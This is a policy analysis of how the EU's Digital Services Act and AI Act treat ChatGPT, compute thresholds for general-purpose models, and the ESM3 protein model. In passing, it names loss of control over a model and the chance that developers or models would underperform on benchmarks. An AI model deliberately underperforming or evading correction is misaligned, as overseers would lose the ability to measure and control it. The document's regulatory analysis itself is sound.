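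It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an "intermediary", because an intermediary carries or stores other people's material, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT stores feedback from its users and is therefore a kind of hosting service. This reasoning is weak, because nearly every online service stores something its users have typed. Tobias Mast, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), finds the classification reasonable but notes that legislators designed the DSA for services that distribute third-party content. Even ordinary search engines are a special case, and some of the rules will fit chatbots imperfectly.

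In a very short public explanation, the Commission said ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". Mast noted on September 3 that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their own designations in the EU courts, but as of February no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

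The Commission could have called ChatGPT a "very large online platform" instead, the category for social media and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have helped OpenAI. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that a model's output is someone else's content. The label would also have fit ChatGPT poorly, since most conversations with it are private. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day because they let users spread content to the public.

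### Conversations without a web search

The 159.1 million people are users of ChatGPT's search feature, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Politico's reporters, whose article Stan summarizes, give the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply when the same person then discusses whom to vote for, even though that discussion could influence the vote more.

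A cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps, according to MLex. The Commission has designated only part of a service before. Its designation of WhatsApp covers only Channels, the broadcasting feature, and its designation of Snapchat covers the social network but not private messages.

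OpenAI may have to assess the conversations anyway. Article 34 covers risks from the design or functioning of a service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as a related system. Vergnolle relied partly on the same words to argue that X should have assessed Grok. Even if the argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI must examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources, because that affects search results too. This would probably cover political bias in the model, but less of what happens in a long private conversation where nobody looks anything up.

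### What 0.15% of users amounts to

Conversations about suicide show how much depends on that question. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users worldwide at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*:

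0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

At the same rate, a service with 10,000 weekly users would have 15 such people.

The figure counts people in distress and does not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of them might have felt the same without it, and some may have called a crisis line because ChatGPT suggested it. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not confide in a chatbot.

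The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI explains that its detection system has to allow some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If it wrongly counted 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes.

Reach would matter even if the number were much lower. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1 in 100 of these people, that would be 12,000 people a week, compared with about one person every seven weeks at the service with 10,000 users. In both cases the failure would affect only about 1 user in 67,000 each week, so an inspector who read the conversations of a thousand users would almost certainly miss it. The provider of the larger service would have enough cases to find and correct the pattern, and a small improvement in the model could help thousands of people.

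OpenAI reported that, in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to get wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. The company also wrote the standards and ran the test, although outside clinicians who reviewed other responses also found improvement. Under the DSA, auditors and vetted researchers could examine such figures if the duties extend to conversations that don't use search.

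### Small services with serious risks

If 5% of a companion app's 200,000 users became harmfully dependent on it, 10,000 people would be harmed. A service where this happened to 0.15% of users would need about 6.7 million users to harm as many people. The companion app would have no duty to assess systemic risks under the DSA, because it has less than half a percent of the users needed for designation.

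In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) wrote that chatbots such as Character.AI are in a regulatory gray zone. The small nudification sites that Shultz and colleagues studied are another example, and the EU needed a use-based ban to cover them. The number of users matters even less when the risk is help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because one capable and malicious user could be enough to cause serious harm.

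Lowering the threshold would bring in more of these services, but compliance is expensive. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate of €260 million a year for a single large platform. A start-up would presumably pay far less, but the duties to assess, audit and share data don't shrink in proportion to the number of users. For small services with one obvious danger, a rule about that danger is probably cheaper and more effective.

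### One model behind many products

The DSA counts the users of each service separately. If ten companies build apps on the same model and each app has 10 million users in the EU, the model could reach as many as 100 million people without any of the apps meeting the threshold.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose counting a model's users instead. They want reach to be one factor in deciding which general-purpose models have "systemic risk" under the AI Act, whose main test is based on capabilities. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study, but outside experts wrote it and their views are not the Commission's.

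Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation, for instance, might sway a few users, and with millions of users it could shift public debate, even if the model isn't especially advanced. They consider such risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but think they are "almost certainly materialising right now". The mechanism is plausible, though they support it with examples rather than measurements of how much chatbots have changed people's opinions.

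Their measure is the number of people who send a model more than a set number of requests in a period such as a month. The minimum should be above one, to exclude people who try a model only once. Companies that run a website or app would count registered accounts, or internet addresses where people can use the model without an account. Companies that let other firms' software connect to a model through an API would count the customers who connect. Each company would report its totals every month, and a public authority would add them up for each model.

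Counting each API customer as one user can produce a total that is far too low. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 2 million users and 5,000 customers connect through its API, one of which runs an app with 3 million users. The developer would report 2,005,000 users, although about 5 million people use the model. Röttger and colleagues would require the app's owner to report as well, which brings the total to 5,005,000. They expect the effect of counting some people twice to be negligible.

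The experts reject ways of measuring use that don't require companies to cooperate. Downloads and online mentions indicate popularity rather than use, and cannot be limited to the EU. Surveys are unreliable because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Companies would therefore have to supply the data, but the study does not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand it. The experts also could not say exactly where the thresholds should be, because so little usage data is public. They suggest that companies with thousands of users should report, which might mean hundreds of companies. They also suggest that reach should count as a risk factor only for models with millions of users.

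The measure would still miss people who don't interact with a model directly. It would count the claims staff who use the insurer's chatbot, but not the customers whose files the chatbot summarizes. The study also leaves out labor market disruption, because that comes from the spread of AI in general and not from one model.

Even a perfect count would bring models under duties written mostly for other dangers. The four risks that the AI Act's code of practice singles out all come from advanced capabilities. Röttger and colleagues found that a draft of the code treated discrimination and risks to democracy as secondary. They think most of the duties are general enough to extend to bias, but a developer could still devote most of its assessment to weapons and cyberattacks and leave bias unassessed.

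### The AI Act's 10,000 business users

The AI Act already gives reach a limited role. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to give a model systemic-risk status. These include the number of registered end-users, with no set threshold, and the model's impact on the EU market, along with several criteria unrelated to reach. The Commission presumes a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

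Counting business users could reveal a model hidden behind many products, since the companies that build on it are business users. But the measure is crude because it counts a one-person consultancy the same as a bank with millions of customers, and it includes firms that have access to the model but hardly use it.

Meeting the figure creates a presumption about only one of the criteria, so it does not automatically bring a model under the systemic-risk duties. The Act is inconsistent about whether reach alone could be enough. Recital 111 presents a large market impact as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the definition in Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to those capabilities. Only the definition is binding, so a popular but unremarkable model would probably be hard to designate. Hacker and colleagues make the related complaint that the annex's wider criteria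 remain tied to a definition centered on the most advanced models.

### Nearly two years from growth to duties

OpenAI's reports show that a service can grow faster than the law's timetable allows for. The first two figures in the table come from Search Engine Land, the third from Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the fourth from PPC Land, and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

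| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Spring 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The average for the six months to March 2025 was just under 45 million. Because the number was rising fast, the monthly count had probably passed the threshold before that period ended, even though the average had not. OpenAI published its first figure above the threshold on October 22, 2025. The Commission was still assessing the service when OpenAI reported about 159 million the following April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). It designated the service ten months after the October report.

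OpenAI then had four months to prepare for the extra duties, which apply "by January 2027" according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They begin nearly two years after ChatGPT search probably passed 45 million users, and its reported average user count has more than quadrupled in that time. The DSA's general rules for search engines already applied, but they do not require an assessment of systemic risks.

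Part of this delay should not recur. The Commission has now decided that a chatbot with web search can be a search engine, so it could designate the next one faster. Once a service is under the strictest rules, its provider must also assess risky new functions before launch, without waiting for another user count. Penalties may still take a long time. The Commission fined Temu almost exactly two years after designating it, and at that pace a first fine for OpenAI would come in late summer 2028.

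## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on how much computation goes into training a model, and the strictest rules start at 10^25 FLOP. The rules can therefore apply to a model before anyone has used it, whereas the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act start only after a service has become popular.

### Two thresholds, a hundred times apart

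Article 3(63) of the Act defines general-purpose AI models by their "significant generality" and the range of tasks they can do, but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

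Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

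Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so an unchanged model that was among the best in 2023 may no longer have high-impact capabilities in 2026.

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation finds high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act does not name any benchmarks for the evaluation, but it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

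### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A company must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the company must track the total in case later training pushes it over the threshold.

Under Article 52, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model for Baltic languages that scores far below the leading models. It could submit benchmark results and details of the model's design and data to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. It might well succeed, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one is only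 20% above it. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply until the Commission accepts its arguments.

The European Commission considers a highly capable model a risk even when it has safeguards, which the Commission treats as part of how the provider manages that risk. It will therefore not accept the argument that safeguards make such a model harmless.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises on the Act. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the number of users. The European Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months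 if it has new reasons.

### What providers have to do

Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and they must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's code of practice, or else show that its own methods are adequate. The code requires providers to assess four risks in every case:

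- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could help someone make or use such a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People could become unable to direct, correct or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offense.** The model could help someone attack computer systems, or could carry out the attack itself.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behavior of many people, or of a few with important decisions to make.

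Providers must also look for other systemic risks, but they have much more discretion over which ones they find worth assessing.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it can demand information, access to a model for testing, or measures to reduce risk. It can also restrict sales of a model or have the provider withdraw it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

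The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

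### Estimating the compute

For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

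| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed small model in the Commission's guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model from 2024, took nearly four times as much compute as the threshold. The figure in the table matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models.

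DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, used only a third of the training compute set by the threshold. It is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. Mistakenly putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. A developer would need to train a model with 37 billion active parameters on about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

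A provider can instead estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the European Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes that training achieves half that speed. At that rate, a company with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks.

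The Commission allows estimates of training compute to be off by 30% in either direction. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith and not notify the Commission, even though the true figure is just above the threshold.

### The case for counting compute

Training compute is a single number that reflects both the size of a model and the amount of its training data, and a provider can calculate it fairly easily. It is also available early, because a company has to reserve its chips before training. By contrast, according to Recital 111 of the Act, the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after its release.

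A compute threshold also avoids the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in capability triggers, that they give developers a reason not to test. A company that never tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks still has to report how much computation it used.

A high threshold also spares most small companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's comments suggest that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will spare fewer small companies over time.

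Compute is much harder for outsiders to count. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but describes only nine of its compute estimates for them as high-precision. When developers publish too little information, its researchers often infer compute from benchmark scores, and in their tests this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. The Commission can now demand the figures, but only if it suspects that a provider has failed to notify it.

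### What the count misses

The guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". They also specify which computation a provider has to include.

| Computation spent on | Does it count toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters, at any stage of training | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
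| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | No |

Developers keep improving their algorithms, which lets them get more ability out of the same computation. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1-405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's tests of its method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores also suggest how much efficiency can vary. The scores of DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, implied 4.6 times the compute it actually used. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it over the threshold. The Qwen result proves little by itself, because an error of that size is normal for the method.

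Article 51 still classifies such a model as having systemic risk, whatever its compute, if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches the most advanced models. But the European Commission reads the Act as requiring notification only when a model passes the compute threshold, or when someone substantially modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This will remain so unless the Commission adds benchmarks. A developer could therefore be subject to all the duties without having to tell anyone, and the Commission would have to identify the model on its own.

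Developers now often improve a trained model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. The Commission's method covers most of this work, but the simple formula does not. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each problem and then trains on the best one. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Each token the model trains on therefore takes about 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter. A provider that used the simple formula, which counts only the six for training, would report less than a quarter of the true figure for this stage.

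The rule is less clear for models that a company keeps training after release. Recital 111 describes the cumulative total as computation "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells providers to monitor that total throughout the model's life. On the Commission's reading, a model could cross the threshold after it is already on the market.

Some models do better if they reason at length before they respond, but the recital's definition leaves this computation out. It is tiny compared with training. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, or roughly two billionths of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Yet that reasoning may let a model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cited against California's SB 1047, is an example. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini and its successors,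 o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably also below the EU's threshold, which is lower than SB 1047's.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities with relatively little compute. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 3 × 10^24 to train a small one that learns from it. The small model's total includes the compute used to generate its private training data, but not the 4 × 10^26 used to train the large model. The small model could therefore stay well below the threshold while inheriting abilities from a model at 40 times the threshold. If the same company makes both, the Commission might treat them as one model, because it counts a provider's further development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The Commission does not explain how this fits with leaving out the large model's training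 compute. If a rival distills the large model, the small model would normally count as a new one.

The rule on modifications is also lenient. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model.

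The threshold therefore deals fairly well with reinforcement learning and poorly with the rest. The Commission could fill these gaps by designating models, since the criteria for designation go well beyond compute. But it would have to designate them one at a time, after someone had found a reason to examine each model.

### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP covers releases up to about mid-2025. Its researchers thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Nearly all of the 33 came out before the rules began to apply, so those on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

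Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They assumed that the computation available for AI would grow about fourfold each year, and that developers would divide it among large and small models roughly as they did between 2017 and 2023.

The forecast only approximates the number of models that fall under the AI Act. It may overcount because it includes models that companies may release only in China, and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. It may also undercount because Kumar and Manning's data covers only "notable" models, and they did not count versions that other companies have modified. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

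Even the lower end would be a lot of work for the AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit did not grow and all 165 models in the median forecast needed its attention, each person would have four or five. Many of those models would be ordinary by then, since training xAI's Grok-3 had already used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2025, or 46 times the threshold.

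### The debate over updating it

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority.

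Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi called the threshold outdated and expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. The Digital Omnibus did not change it. The version of Article 51 in force on July 27 still sets it at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a new figure since.

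The simplest change would be to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have remained above it. But the number would not stay low for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median projection is 81 by the end of 2028, well over twice the number Epoch AI counted above 10^25 FLOP in 2025.

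A higher threshold would also make efficient models easier to miss. Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets push unremarkable models over the threshold, while better algorithms let capable ones stay below it. If the Commission reviews the number and leaves other criteria for later, as the February note suggests, it could reduce its workload by excluding unremarkable models but miss more of the capable ones.

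Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, the median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A relative threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative. With Grok-3 as the largest model, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1-405B would have fallen just below it. But a company could not know its obligations without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, and many of them keep that secret. The Commission could announce a new figure each year, based on what providers report to it.

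CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, objects to single-dimension thresholds in general, which it sees as a significant shift from the Act's original technologically neutral approach. The European Commission has said it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. Benchmarks would address the problem of efficient models most directly, but they could give developers a reason to underperform on them. It is probably better to keep compute as the trigger for notification and use tests to decide which models need the full set of duties.

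### Harm from ordinary models

None of these changes would answer Hacker and colleagues' objection that the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Suppose 300 companies build CV-screening tools on the same model, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it consistently underrates people with gaps in their employment. Its training compute is below the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk, and it lacks high-impact capabilities. The high-risk rules will eventually apply to each screening tool, but nobody has to assess the error they share.

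The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines state that a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. The provider of a less capable model could therefore avoid the duties even if thousands of companies use it. As the best models improve, more providers will be able to argue that their models lack high-impact capabilities.

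The word "specific" could also exclude some harms from advanced models. If a leading model and a three-year-old one both underrate the same job applicants, the leading model's provider can argue that the bias does not come from the model's high-impact capabilities. On that reading, discrimination may fall outside the definition even when the model itself is covered.

The narrow definition has a reasonable defense. Discrimination law and the high-risk list already deal with biased hiring, whereas no use-based rule deals well with a model that can help make a weapon. Applying Article 55 to every popular model would also burden small developers with tests for dangers their models are unlikely to pose. But the Commission could require a lighter assessment for widely used models, limited to bias and shared errors, if legislators gave it the power. Counting a model's users, as Röttger and colleagues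 propose, would help identify these models, though legislators would probably have to amend Article 3(65) first.

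## ESM3, a biological model outside the European categories

ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. The company EvolutionaryScale introduced it in June 2024. Models like this could help researchers develop medicines and vaccines, but some biosecurity experts worry that they could also help someone make a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess that risk. EvolutionaryScale probably doesn't have to, because ESM3 is specialized.

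### What the model does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained ESM3 on 2.78 billion natural proteins. They converted each protein's sequence, shape and known functions into tokens, hid some tokens at random, and trained the model to fill them in. A user can therefore give ESM3 part of a protein's description, such as a section of the desired shape and a few keywords, and the model supplies the rest.

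The company's scientists tested this on fluorescent proteins, which make jellyfish glow and which biologists use as tools. Hayes and Rives (2025) explain in a supplement to the published version of the paper that the prompt fixed only 7 of the 229 amino acids and part of the shape. One of the first 88 designs they tested in the lab was unlike known proteins but glowed only about one-fiftieth as brightly as natural ones. They used ESM3 to refine it, tested 90 more designs, and found a bright protein that differs from its closest known relative at 96 positions. They estimate that natural proteins this different are more than 500 million years of evolution apart. This estimate is rough because it comes from a straight line fitted to proteins from six species of corals and their relatives.

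Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3, a milestone AI model for biology* mentions new cancer treatments and proteins that capture carbon as possible uses. The article is publicity from a company whose cloud service offers the model, but a tool that can design working proteins would plausibly be useful in medicine. The same ability could also help someone who wants to cause harm.

ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, which is free for academic research. The two larger versions are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

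### The Act's tests

None of the eight areas on the AI Act's high-risk list in Annex III covers protein design or laboratory research, so the list does not include ESM3's uses. A medical device that contained ESM3 might be high-risk, but its provider would assess whether the device was safe for patients and would not have to consider what other people could design with the model.

The model is also below Article 51's compute threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 FLOP. Training the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of that.

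It is harder to decide whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model at all. It can generate protein sequences, predict proteins' shapes and identify their functions, but the Act does not explain whether a range of tasks within one field is enough. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds support for both answers in the recitals. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99, however, gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples.

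The European Commission's 2025 guidelines lean toward excluding ESM3, because their rule of thumb requires a model to be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and to be able to generate language, images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It counts computer code as text, but probably did not mean to include chains of amino acids. One of its examples of a model outside the rules was trained with 10^24 FLOP but models only "weather patterns or physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues think this example closely matches ESM3.

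They also write that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage, which is slightly too strong because users can prompt the model with English keywords for a protein's function. Still, recognizing keywords from a fixed list is very different from generating language.

The guidelines are more flexible than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. A model that fails the rule of thumb can still, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it has significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission could apply this exception to ESM3 without changing the guidelines, but it would have to accept that tasks within biology can be varied enough to qualify.

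### A figure for the wrong model

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version of ESM3 because it is the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run. They write that training it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, so that even this version exceeds the 10^23 guideline tenfold. But Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version. The supplement by Hayes and Rives lists all three:

| Version of ESM3 | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
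|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters (open) | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 37 times lower |
| 7.7 billion parameters | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 times lower |
| 98.5 billion parameters | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 times higher |

The usual formula multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For the open model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, it gives about 2.7 × 10^21 operations, which confirms the figure. The full dataset of 771 billion tokens would give 6.5 × 10^21, but the smaller versions trained on only part of it. A single server with eight H100 chips, running at half their top speed, could do the open model's computation in about eight days. Many university labs could presumably manage that.

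The correction undermines part of the argument, because the open model meets neither half of the Commission's rule of thumb. Dropping the language requirement, as Qureshi and colleagues propose, would not be enough to make it qualify. Their point about Recital 98 still holds, because it depends on parameters rather than compute. The gap they identified is also wider than they thought, since the version with the fewest access controls is the furthest below every compute threshold.

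The open model is probably less capable than Qureshi and colleagues imply. They expect the larger versions to do better on hard tasks but describe the core functionality as the same. Hayes and Rives tested how often the models could design a protein around a required arrangement of atoms. After extra training for such tasks, the largest model solved about 66% of them within 128 attempts, while a 1.4-billion-parameter version solved 19%.

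### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. One criterion is the type of inputs and outputs, "e.g. biological sequences". Qureshi and colleagues take this as evidence that legislators were thinking of biological risks.

However, the annex applies only to "a general-purpose AI model", so the Commission would first have to decide that ESM3 is one, even if it has a dangerous ability. On this reading, the mention of biological sequences still has a purpose, because it could apply to a general chatbot that also works with protein or genetic sequences.

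If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the European Commission would still need to find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The annex refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests comparing ESM3 with other protein models rather than with chatbots. Under Recital 111, the Commission must decide based on an overall assessment of the criteria. The largest ESM3 might have qualified in 2024. The case for the open version is weaker, and newer protein models may have overtaken both by now.

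The developer of a model trained on billions of proteins may therefore not have to assess anything, even though the developer of a leading chatbot has to assess whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. In the terms used earlier, the harm from the protein model is not covered.

### The American threshold for biological models

For a little over a year, the United States had a compute-based trigger that suited models like ESM3 better. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order had no language requirement. Both thresholds were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own conditions.

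Training the largest ESM3 took more than ten times the compute set by the biological threshold, and protein sequences made up about 63% of its unique training tokens, so the reporting rules would probably have covered it. EvolutionaryScale would then have had to report how it trained the model, how it protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, including any on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. These duties would not have applied to the open version, just as the EU's do not.

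President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as The White House (2025) confirmed in a letter to Congress that March.

### How much such tools raise the risk

Researchers disagree about whether AI tools for biology make an attack more likely. According to Qureshi and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues argues that current tools are highly capable but unlikely to add much to real-world risk. It also warns that the risk is hard to assess because few robust models of it exist. Brent and McKelvey, also writing in 2025, think AI is highly likely to make it significantly easier for bad actors to develop chemical or biological weapons. Their paper's title refers to AI foundation models in general, so the two papers may partly be about different systems.

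The dispute is partly about how much it matters if a tool helps with only some steps of an attack. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They say Peppin and colleagues think a tool adds meaningful risk only if it changes the outcome on its own. Qureshi and colleagues reply that help with several steps adds up, citing a mathematical model by Sandberg and Nelson.

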